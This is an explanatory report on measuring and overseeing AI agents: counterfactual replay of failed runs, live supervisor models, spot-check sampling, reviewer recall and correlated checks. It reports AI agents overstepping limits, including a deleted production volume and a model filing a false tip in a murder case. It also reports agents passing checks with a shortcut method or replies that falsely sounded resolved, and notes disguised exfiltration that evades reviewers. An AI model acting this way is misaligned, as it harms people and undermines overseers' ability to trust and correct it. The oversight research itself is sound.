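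Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, and by convention the failure was labeled at the point where it gave up, which is usually the end of the run. On three sets of failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. When they counted only failures with a step that replay could verify, the rule did little better than chance.

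These high figures don't apply to every benchmark. On the hand-crafted part of Who&When, an older and widely used benchmark, always naming the last step was right only 12% of the time. But other benchmarks have different shortcuts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one whose developers had inserted the errors, choosing the last step that contained any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time.

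### How ReplayRCA scores a diagnosis

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) judge a diagnosis by whether acting on it makes the agent succeed. Their benchmark simulates an online retailer where an agent, called the worker, handles refunds, product recalls and stock records. A program checks the final state exactly, down to the cent for refunds.

When a run fails, a second model reads all of it. This model is told that the run failed but not why, and it names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step by repeating all the earlier actions, and confirms that every result matches the record byte for byte. It then executes the replacement, and the same worker continues alone. The software removes or shortens any free text in the replacement, which prevents the diagnosing model from passing the worker a plan.

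The worker might have succeeded on a second try without any help. To allow for this, the software also replays the worker's original action at the same step, as a placebo, and lets the worker continue from there. It runs five continuations of each kind:

```
causal repair = success rate after the replacement action
                − success rate after the original action
```

If the worker succeeds in all five continuations after the replacement and in one of five after the original action, causal repair is 100% − 20% = +80 percentage points.

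Several models received this score on a run in which the worker had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The run took 44 steps and failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The table shows what the 13 models in the study proposed.

| Replacement action | Success after replacement | Success after original | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email (7 models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
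| Step 43: send a different email (2 models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up an order (2 models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order (1 model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 (1 model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

A label could give full credit to everyone who chose step 34, even though looking up one order helped much more than looking up the other. It also couldn't show that the larger refund made things worse.

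### Results on 62 failures

Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with an average causal repair of +51.3 points over 62 failures (95% confidence interval +40 to +63). Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. For 5 of the failures, no model made a successful repair in any continuation. Some of these may have needed more than one correction, which the benchmark doesn't allow.

The scores don't give a reliable ranking. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant. Settings mattered as much as the choice of model. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran below its maximum reasoning effort in the main test. When Canale and Soulis raised the effort to the maximum, its score rose to +47.4, which would have put it fourth. The other Claude models also ran below their maximum, so their scores may be too low as well.

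The placebo was necessary because replaying the worker's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time. A benchmark score based on raw successes would therefore have included successes due to luck.

The shortcut of always choosing the last step lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score from +45.2, when it could choose any step, to +28.1. But when models chose the last step freely, the worker succeeded 90% of the time, mostly because the run had needed only one more action to finish.

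Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they matched a label, using the step that most other models chose as the label. GPT-6 Astra came first, choosing that step in 87% of cases, but it was eighth in causal repair. This is only suggestive because the ranks are uncertain, but it fits the example above, where the step alone did not determine whether a repair worked.

### Intervening during the run

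A second track tested whether models could prevent the same failures. A supervising model followed a recorded run without knowing how it would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could either let the worker proceed or intervene by replacing the action, but it could intervene only once. Canale and Soulis used 87 runs, the 62 failures and 25 successes, and deducted 5 points for every intervention.

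| Supervisor | Net score, all 87 runs | Causal repair on failing runs, live | Causal repair on the same runs, after the fact | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | +47.1 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | Not tested | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | +32.3 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | +37.1 | 8 of 25 |
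| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | +45.2 | 3 of 25 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterward but the weakest at supervising live. On the same failures, it scored 14.5 points lower live, a statistically significant gap. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference, so the result doesn't show that the two skills generally diverge, but it is a reason not to choose a supervisor by how well it explains failures.

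Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, and every other supervisor intervened in at least 59. But Sol made the worker read a document or look something up in 81% of the failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the others, and it tended to intervene earlier. The worker then still had to make the later decision and could repeat its mistake.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the leader. It had also been the worker in 41 of the 62 failures, where it ran without extended reasoning. As a supervisor, it ran at maximum effort, so it was often correcting mistakes that the same model had made with less reasoning.

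All five supervisors look better in this test than they would in ordinary use, because 71% of the runs were heading for failure. Failures are rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the supervisors' interventions would be unnecessary. The test also had only 25 successful runs, which is too few to measure false alarm rates precisely.

### What a successful repair proves

Canale and Soulis built their environment to allow replay, which few live business systems do. Every tool gives the same response to the same request in the same state, and the software can restore any earlier state.

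The researchers also selected runs with stable outcomes. A failed run became a candidate only if the worker failed at least two of three attempts at the task. They then replayed each candidate five times from its first irreversible action, keeping failed runs if at most one replay succeeded and successful runs if at least four did. Of 143 candidate runs, 103 remained.

The results therefore apply to mistakes that an agent makes consistently, and stronger agents may make fewer of these. Qwen 3.8 Flash, the most reliable worker, produced only three consistent failures in 210 attempts at one family of tasks, and none passed the stability test. When a failure is a rare accident, the agent will often succeed on a second try whatever the investigator changes, so a repair can't raise the success rate much. Five continuations are also too few to judge a single failure, since the +20 in the example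 comes from one success.

A repair can work without identifying the original cause. If the coat agent skipped the policy at step 5 and paid the wrong refund at step 40, an investigator could repair the run at either step. Correcting the refund at step 40 would satisfy the customer, but an agent that skips policies would stay in service. Canale and Soulis accept this because their score measures whether a correction works, and they suggest that a study of why agents fail also needs labels.

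Rerunning the whole task provides even weaker evidence. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) points out that a fresh attempt may succeed by a different route and never encounter the original problem. It recommends keeping everything before the intervention unchanged, then checking both whether the task succeeded and whether the correction removed the mechanism behind the failure.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp identify a further complication when an investigator edits the agent's history instead of its action. Suppose the agent deleted the wrong file, and the investigator restores the run to just after the deletion but removes the deletion from the history that the agent sees. The file is still missing, so this can test how the memory of the mistake affects the agent, but measuring the mistake's whole effect requires going back to before the deletion.

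### When nobody recorded the response

Changing a step in a replay may lead the agent to request information that it never requested in the original run. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the PocketOS agent would have stopped if it had first looked up which services used the volume. If the agent never made that query in the original run, the record doesn't contain the result. The investigator can't get it from the hosting provider's live system either, because the volume is gone.

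*RagHarnessDebugger* (Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for auditing a system that answers questions about contracts and then tries to repair its own answers. The tool counts a replay as supported only when recorded outputs cover everything the changed decision depends on. For example, if the system has already produced and checked two candidate answers, an investigator can work out which one a different acceptance rule would have chosen. But if the new rule would have made a model read another passage, the replay needs a response that nobody recorded, so the tool marks it as unsupported.

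Much useful work is still possible within this limit. Dechtiar and colleagues used the audit and an analysis of labelled errors to revise the system. The rate at which it turned right answers into wrong ones then fell from 5.3% to 0.9%, and from 4.4% to 1.2% on a separate set of contracts.

Outside the boundary, a replay can mislead if the software fills the gap without reporting it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of stored responses is not enough when the agent makes different requests, and calls for an explicit rule for handling requests that match nothing in the record. In NovaFabric's experimental mode for altered replays, a changed model response reaches the agent's program, but a changed tool response appears only in the new record. An investigator who didn't know this might conclude that the tool's response made no difference, when the agent never received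 the changed response.

ReplayRCA avoids the problem because its simulated retailer can answer any query the worker makes. Counterfactual replay thus needs a working copy of every system the agent might use, much as a trial run before the action does.

### Turning an incident into a test

Replaying a run comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, but it can still improve the checks on later runs. Chawla and Koul do this with cut-point replay, which runs chosen parts of a recorded incident with new code and takes the rest from the record.

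In one example, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the agent's trading tool takes the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The developers add a limit to the tool. To test it, they run the new tool on the model's recorded request, preferably in a sandbox, since the tool could otherwise place a real order. The test passes if the tool blocks the sale. If the test also used the tool's recorded response, it would show the original sale whatever the developers had changed.

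Chawla and Koul tried this on six constructed incidents, including the deletion of a production file. The tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the corrected code every time. The researchers then made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools. The tests detected 51, and none of the other 141 would have let the recorded unsafe action through. Because the researchers wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together and used simulated models, the results show that the method works as designed but don't measure how many faults it would catch in practice.

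Each recording also tests only one input. A test based on the PocketOS incident could confirm that a new safeguard blocks the same deletion request, but an agent might still get past the safeguard by deleting the volume with a different command.

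## What can human spot checks establish?

Replaying the coat refund can show that the agent pays $212 once it has read the returns policy. Someone at the shop has to decide whether they would rather have sent the customer a new coat, and whether the missing $14 matters enough to reopen the case, because the replay can't show either.

### What people alone can supply

People can tell an overseer what they wanted from a task and whether they accept an outcome that nobody foresaw. Records, rules and simulations contain this information only if somebody has already put it there. But only the person who set the task knows directly what they wanted, so a hired reviewer has to infer it from the instructions, much as a language model does.

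*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance and passed. Nobody had foreseen this outcome, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. They did not accept it as a valid method.

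A program could have checked for an average per fly, but only if somebody had thought to require one. Now that the laboratory has seen the shortcut, it can add the requirement to its automatic checks.

A person's verdict can change while the agent works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a technology firm use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. The participants' idea of a correct result often shifted during the task, and one noticed an error but thought it acceptable. The researchers adjusted their own success criteria to match the participants' changes. An overseer who relies on such a verdict should record when the person gave it and what they had seen by then.

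People may also be unsure whether an agent's action was acceptable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each participant dealt with 18 agent actions, 7 of which the researchers had classified in advance as overreach. Afterwards, participants marked each action that had run as "Fine with it," "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure." A review form without the last option would record doubt as approval or complaint.

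### Before, during and after the action

Approval before an action can prevent all of its harm, but the person has to decide before seeing any effects. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, an approval prompt that gave only the PocketOS volume's identifier might not have saved Crane's data. The paper also cites work on "approval laundering", in which the user approves one action and a different one runs. An approval is therefore useful only if the software executes exactly what the person saw.

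Live monitoring lets a person stop an agent partway through a task. Passi and Singh consider it harder than reviewing a finished run, because the person has to interpret just as much detail while the agent keeps acting and revising its plan. Live monitoring is suited to catching mistakes that build up slowly, but not ones as fast as the PocketOS deletion.

Review afterwards gives people time to gather evidence, and the overseer can limit it to a sample, but it can still be a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a run in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read their 7,230-word log.

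Any harm continues until somebody carries out the review. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model wrote in the page's tip form that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

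The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Someone who read the message before it was sent could have rejected it without a rule. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive form submissions as one of four categories of unintended action, and describes the impact of the known cases as minimal. Anthropic's review did not limit the impact in this case, because it found the tip after 72 days.

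### How many checks it takes

If a share p of an agent's actions is bad, each random check has a 1 − p chance of landing on an acceptable one. The chance that n checks include at least one bad action is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If one action in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including a bad one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 checks.

Reviewers also miss some of the bad actions they check. To account for this, the overseer replaces p with r × p, where r is the reviewers' recall. If they miss 30%, r is 0.7 and the overseer needs about 4,300 checks.

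The same arithmetic gives the average delay before reviewers notice a recurring problem. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them bad, and reviewers with 70% recall check 100 at random. They have a 10% chance of selecting the bad action and a 70% chance of recognising it if they do, so they find it on 7% of days. The first discovery takes about two weeks on average, by which time the agent has taken about 14 bad actions.

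Sampling offers little protection against a mistake that happens once. Reviewers who check 5% of all actions have a 5% chance of selecting the mistaken one, whether the agent takes a thousand actions or a million. Spot checks are much better at estimating how often an agent goes wrong than at catching a single disaster such as the PocketOS deletion.

### When a sample contains no bad actions

If n random checks find nothing wrong, the overseer can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad actions is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from asking which rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

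```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n        since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

After 300 clean checks, the overseer can put the rate of bad actions below 1%. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, this still allows for almost 100 bad actions daily. If reviewers catch only 70% of the bad actions they check, the limit rises to 3/(0.7 × 300), or about 1.4%.

The rule assumes that reviewers select each action independently. In practice, they often have to read a whole run to understand any part of it, and bad actions tend to cluster. If an agent completes 1,000 runs of 100 actions each, and deletes 100 customer accounts in one run but does nothing bad in the others, the overall rate is again one in 1,000. Reviewers who pick 3,000 actions at random from all the runs have about a 95% chance of including a deletion. If they instead read 30 whole runs, which also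 contain 3,000 actions, the chance is only 3%. The sample size is then 30, and finding nothing bad shows only that fewer than about 10% of runs contain a bad action.

Mistakes that cluster in time cause the same difficulty. A clean sample from last month is weak evidence about mistakes that start when a new model or a new kind of task is introduced.

Bad actions that look ordinary are as likely as any others to be in the sample, but reviewers are less likely to recognise them. An agent controlled by an attacker might copy confidential files and label the job a routine backup. A reviewer who catches 70% of ordinary mistakes might catch only 5% of these disguised actions, and 300 clean checks would rule out only rates of disguised actions above 20%. If the reviewer can't recognise them at all, a larger sample doesn't help.

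The sample also has to come from a complete list. Anthropic's first search for security-test incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, but even a careful reading of all of them would not have found the fourth incident, because that run was not included.

### Checking risky actions more often

An overseer can find more bad actions with the same effort by checking some kinds of action more often than others. For example, an agent might take 500 risky actions, such as payments, deletions and emails, and 9,500 routine ones. Ten actions are bad, eight of them in the risky group. The reviewers have time to check 500 actions and, to keep the example simple, recognise every bad action they see.

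| Plan | Risky actions checked | Routine actions checked | Bad actions found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both groups | 25 | 475 | 0.5 |
| More checks on risky actions | 300 | 200 | 4.8 |

The second plan checks the groups at different rates, so to estimate the total number of bad actions, the overseer has to divide the number found in each group by the share of that group checked. Reviewers checked 60% of the risky actions and found five bad ones, which suggests about eight in that group.

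The second plan leaves more doubt about the routine group. By the rule of three, 200 clean checks are consistent with a rate of bad actions of up to 1.5%, or about 140 among the 9,500. With 475 clean checks, the limit would be about 60. The overseer shouldn't cut the routine checks to zero, because they can reveal actions that the software has put in the wrong group, such as a script with a harmless name that deletes files.

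Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts applied this approach on a much larger scale. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for closer review. Reviewing a random sample of the other 98% would show how much the first scan missed.

### How often reviewers notice a bad action

The largest test of human approval appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and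 about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people with a live database at stake might read more carefully. But the stakes were the same throughout, so they don't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%. Fatigue or habit is a more likely cause, although the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

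In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many are clicking by reflex, but the rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, which is more telling because nobody in those sessions is approving commands one by one.

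Reviewers of finished work did better, but still missed most of the hidden defects. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a silent defect. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

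Success rates varied widely around the average. Participants fixed the defect in 75% of attempts at one task and 8% at another. The seven advanced programmers succeeded in 57% of their attempts, and the six beginners in 17%. Participants' experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond running the required tests, but often these checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect through checks aimed at the task's requirements, though in 5 of these they did not recognise the defect.

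People who supervise web agents make similar mistakes. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants working with an agent got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these are not everyday failure rates.

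Supervision can also help. In the study for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing a recording of OpenAI's agent Operator. They let the recording play to approve an action and skipped ahead to reject it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises the study as finding that overseeing an agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages but narrowed their attention and added mental effort. It also cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

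When recall is this low, an overseer needs far more checks. The table shows how many random checks are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad action when one in 1,000 actions is bad.

| Reviewers' recall | Source of the figure | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ideal reviewer | 3,000 |
| 75% | Dissanayake and colleagues, easiest task | 4,000 |
| 39% | Dissanayake and colleagues, all tasks | 7,600 |
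| 13.6% | Anthropic's paid testers | 22,000 |
| 8% | Dissanayake and colleagues, hardest task | 37,400 |

The experiments measured different work under artificial conditions, so none of these figures transfers directly to a particular company's reviewers. But they suggest that the 70% in the earlier example is optimistic for faults that aren't obvious.

### Fatigue and misplaced trust

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Showing them more information doesn't necessarily restore their attention. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip or give up on the reasoning an agent displays because it takes too much time or there is too much of it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found developers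 treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something. When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time may have gone to fixing the code.

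A single success may make people less vigilant. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task whose tests had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop fits Passi and Singh's argument that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because long stretches of good work make people complacent.

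A sensible-looking procedure can have a similar effect. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies often defended a wrong answer by pointing to the reasonable process behind it, and displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with twelve people, participants found errors faster with this display, but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than users of the old display.

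### Agreement between reviewers

Even careful experts disagree, as they did on about one in ten of the AgentRewardBench runs that two of them labelled.

Agreement rates are hard to interpret when bad actions are rare. If two reviewers each flag 1% of actions and never flag the same one, they still agree on 98% of all actions, because both pass nearly everything. Statisticians correct for this with a score called kappa:

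```
kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)
        / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

Two reviewers who each flag 1% of actions at random would agree 98.02% of the time, so the pair in the example has a kappa of about zero, despite 98% agreement. An overseer learns more from the share of flagged actions that both reviewers flagged.

Reviewers can disagree because a policy is unclear, even when nobody was careless. If two reviewers at the coat shop differ over whether a wrong size counts as a fault, the manager has to decide what the policy means, because more training in spotting mistakes won't settle it.

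### What better-designed review can do

Human reviewers' low recall can improve. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 27.8% in those tasks to 51.4% in the next three. They checked about as often as before, but they aimed their checks better and were more likely to recognise a defect when they saw one. Practice may explain part of the gain. Ordinary users rarely get such feedback on the faults they missed.

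What a spot check can establish also depends on the kind of question asked. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Plans may just contain more to object to, since users have preferences about how to do a job but few about individual commands. Even so, only the user can say whether they want the job done that way.

Passi and Singh give an example of a display that directs attention well. For a laboratory task that involved deciding when a walking fly's leg was on the ground, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs as two lines, which should rise and fall alternately, and could see at a glance if they didn't. But one of the laboratory's programming languages counts from zero and another from one, and if an agent confuses them, it attaches every label to the wrong video frame and the plot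 still looks plausible.

They also argue that organisations should give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent or revoke its credentials. Without these, reviewers take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The fieldwork shows in detail how review can fail, but it doesn't measure how often this happens or how much these changes would help.

Overseers can also reserve people's attention for the actions that need it, so that reviewers get few enough prompts to consider each one carefully. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging and later checks for low-risk steps, and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones such as payments and deletions. Despite its testers' poor results, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

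An overseer can measure how well its reviewers perform by using Anthropic's method of planting harmless fakes among the real prompts or logged actions. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 fakes, their recall on that kind of mistake is probably between 60% and 78%, and the overseer can use this figure in the sampling formula instead of a guess. The fakes have to resemble the mistakes that matter, because reviewers who catch every obviously destructive command may still miss a deletion that names the wrong volume.

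## What does agreement between several imperfect checks prove?

To measure a check's recall, an overseer has to know which actions were bad. The overseer knows this for planted fakes, but nobody knows it for certain about an agent's own actions. Overseers usually add a second check instead and assume that an action both checks approve is probably fine. The second approval adds less evidence if the two checks tend to miss the same bad actions, and their verdicts alone don't show whether they do.

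An overseer without a complete answer key can learn something about a check by planting errors, comparing its verdicts on related cases, or estimating error rates from how often several checks agree. Each method rests on assumptions that the overseer can only partly test.

### Planted errors

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) tests a check on access-control rules, which state who may do what with which data. A language model translates sentences from requirements documents into formal rules. To check each rule by back-translation, a program writes it out as an English sentence, and a language model judges whether the original sentence states that rule.

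The check flagged 109 of 120 rules (90.8%) that had been altered for the test to cover more than the original sentence allowed, such as a patient's whole record instead of only the patient's medical identifier. It also flagged 2.3% of 610 unaltered rules. An older set of tests, which examined only whether the rules were well formed, found 11 of the 120 altered rules.

Both rates assume that every altered rule is wrong and every unaltered rule is right. One alteration replaced "notification" with "acceptance" in a sentence about notifications of acceptance and rejection, and the sentence arguably still supports the new rule. In a further test, the check flagged 15 of 58 unaltered rules about actions the system must take, and many of those flags seem to point to real mistakes.

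Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Habib and colleagues marked their system's output for 714 sentences without knowing which system had produced each output, and counted 31 errors. The check, together with a few simple rules that use no language model, sent 75 sentences to review and found 26 of the 31 errors. It missed three of the four errors in which a rule had lost a condition, such as "after registration closes". Lost conditions were not among the six kinds of error the researchers had planted.

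A recall figure from planted errors also means little without the flag rate on matching clean cases. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk, recorded correct runs, and inserted one fault into each of 300 copies. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A language model that read only the customer's request and the reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs of each of these four kinds. Its input was the same as for the clean runs, so it couldn't have detected the faults and was flagging certain kinds of case whether or not they contained one.

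When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It did much worse on runs by a real agent. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs among 60, all because the agent had stopped too early. The model flagged 6 of those 13, whereas it had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the seven runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the issue were resolved. None of the planted faults followed this pattern.

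### Related cases that should match

Metamorphic testing compares verdicts on two related cases. The tester needs to know how the two verdicts should relate, but not the right verdict for either case.

Suppose a program checks refunds at the coat shop. Changing the customer's name should not change its result. If the return postage on a faulty coat rises by $5, the refund that the program accepts should also rise by $5. The second test catches a program that ignores postage, even if nobody has worked out that the correct refund is $212. A program that approves every refund passes the first test but fails the second, so the choice of relations matters.

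The method assumes that the stated relation holds, and it can't detect a check that is consistently wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much error this misses. They tested language models in pairs, giving each model two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so anyone can tell that a model that accepts both has made a mistake without doing the arithmetic.

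In the paper's illustration, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, which proves that they share an error. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so their verdicts look exactly like agreement on the truth.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on three sets of text. Typically, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, depending on the set. Contradictions alone proved only that at least 2% to 11% were false. The researchers also show that unlabelled verdicts can't provide a useful upper limit because, without further assumptions, they are compatible with every jointly accepted claim being false.

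### Error rates from patterns of agreement

Statistical models can go further by making assumptions about how errors arise. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for cases judged by several raters. It starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates each rater's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough if both are given to two groups with different rates of the condition. Its example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in a school district and a sanatorium.

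| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

There are six unknowns: the share of infected people in each group, and a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each test. Each group supplies three independent figures, since the fourth count follows from the total. That gives six equations. With s for the share infected, m for a miss rate and f for a false alarm rate, the equation for "both positive" is:

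```
share both positive = s × (1 − m1) × (1 − m2)  +  (1 − s) × f1 × f2
```

Solving all six equations gives miss rates of 3.39% for the Mantoux test and 3.12% for the Tine test, and false alarm rates of 0.67% and 1.59%. It puts the share infected at 2.68% in the school district and 71.68% in the sanatorium. Putting these figures back into the equation for the school district gives:

```
0.0268 × 0.9661 × 0.9688  +  0.9732 × 0.0067 × 0.0159  ≈  0.0252
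0.0252 × 555 people  ≈  14 people
```

This matches the table, as do the other counts, but six unknowns can usually fit six figures whether or not the model is right. Better evidence comes from 362 patients in the sanatorium study whose tuberculosis a laboratory had confirmed by growing the bacteria. The tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them, close to the estimates.

An overseer could replace the skin tests with two checks on an agent, and the two groups with routine and risky actions. The method would need four assumptions. Bad actions must be more common in one group than in the other, each check must do better than chance, and each check's error rates must be the same in both groups. The two checks must also err independently, so that a bad action missed by one check is no more or less likely than other bad actions to be missed by the second.

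If both checks share a blind spot, the method fails without any sign. Suppose a tenth of the bad actions are disguised so that both checks treat them as acceptable. The model counts them among the acceptable actions and fits the data perfectly, but its estimated miss rates apply only to the other nine tenths. Gorbett and colleagues found this kind of underestimate on film reviews, where a Dawid–Skene estimate intended as an upper limit on shared errors fell below the measured rate for most pairs of models.

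Error rates can also differ between groups of runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three language-model judges on web-agent runs. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% among the longest. The analysis doesn't show that length alone caused the drop, but an overseer who measured these judges only on short runs would badly underrate an agent that works in long ones.

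Ameur and colleagues recommend using random human audits to correct the judge's overall pass rate when the budget allows, with purely statistical estimates as a supplement. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 1,000 runs. A person reviews 100 of them at random and passes 66, where the judge had passed 78. The judge's pass rate was 12 points too high on the audited runs, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 68%. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting with one fixed pair of error rates never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, and its average error for one agent was almost 25 percentage points. With random audits, the average error stayed below 0.3 points for every agent. The audits assume that the reviewers are right, which is a strong assumption for hidden faults because human reviewers have low recall.

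### Why two checks may miss the same action

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad actions. Out of 1,000 bad actions, the first misses 100. If the second check errs independently, it misses 10% of those 100, so 10 bad actions (1%) get past both. If it misses 60% of those 100, 60 bad actions (6%) get past both. The second check's overall miss rate is 10% in both cases, so measuring each check separately can't distinguish them.

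Gorbett and colleagues use the standard formula for this, in which r is the correlation between the two checks' misses:

```
joint miss rate = m1 × m2  +  r × √( m1 × (1 − m1) × m2 × (1 − m2) )

independent:   0.1 × 0.1  +  0     × 0.09  =  0.01
correlated:    0.1 × 0.1  +  0.556 × 0.09  ≈  0.06
```

The rate at which both checks miss can never exceed the miss rate of the better check. If the two rates are equal, the other check catches nothing that the better one missed.

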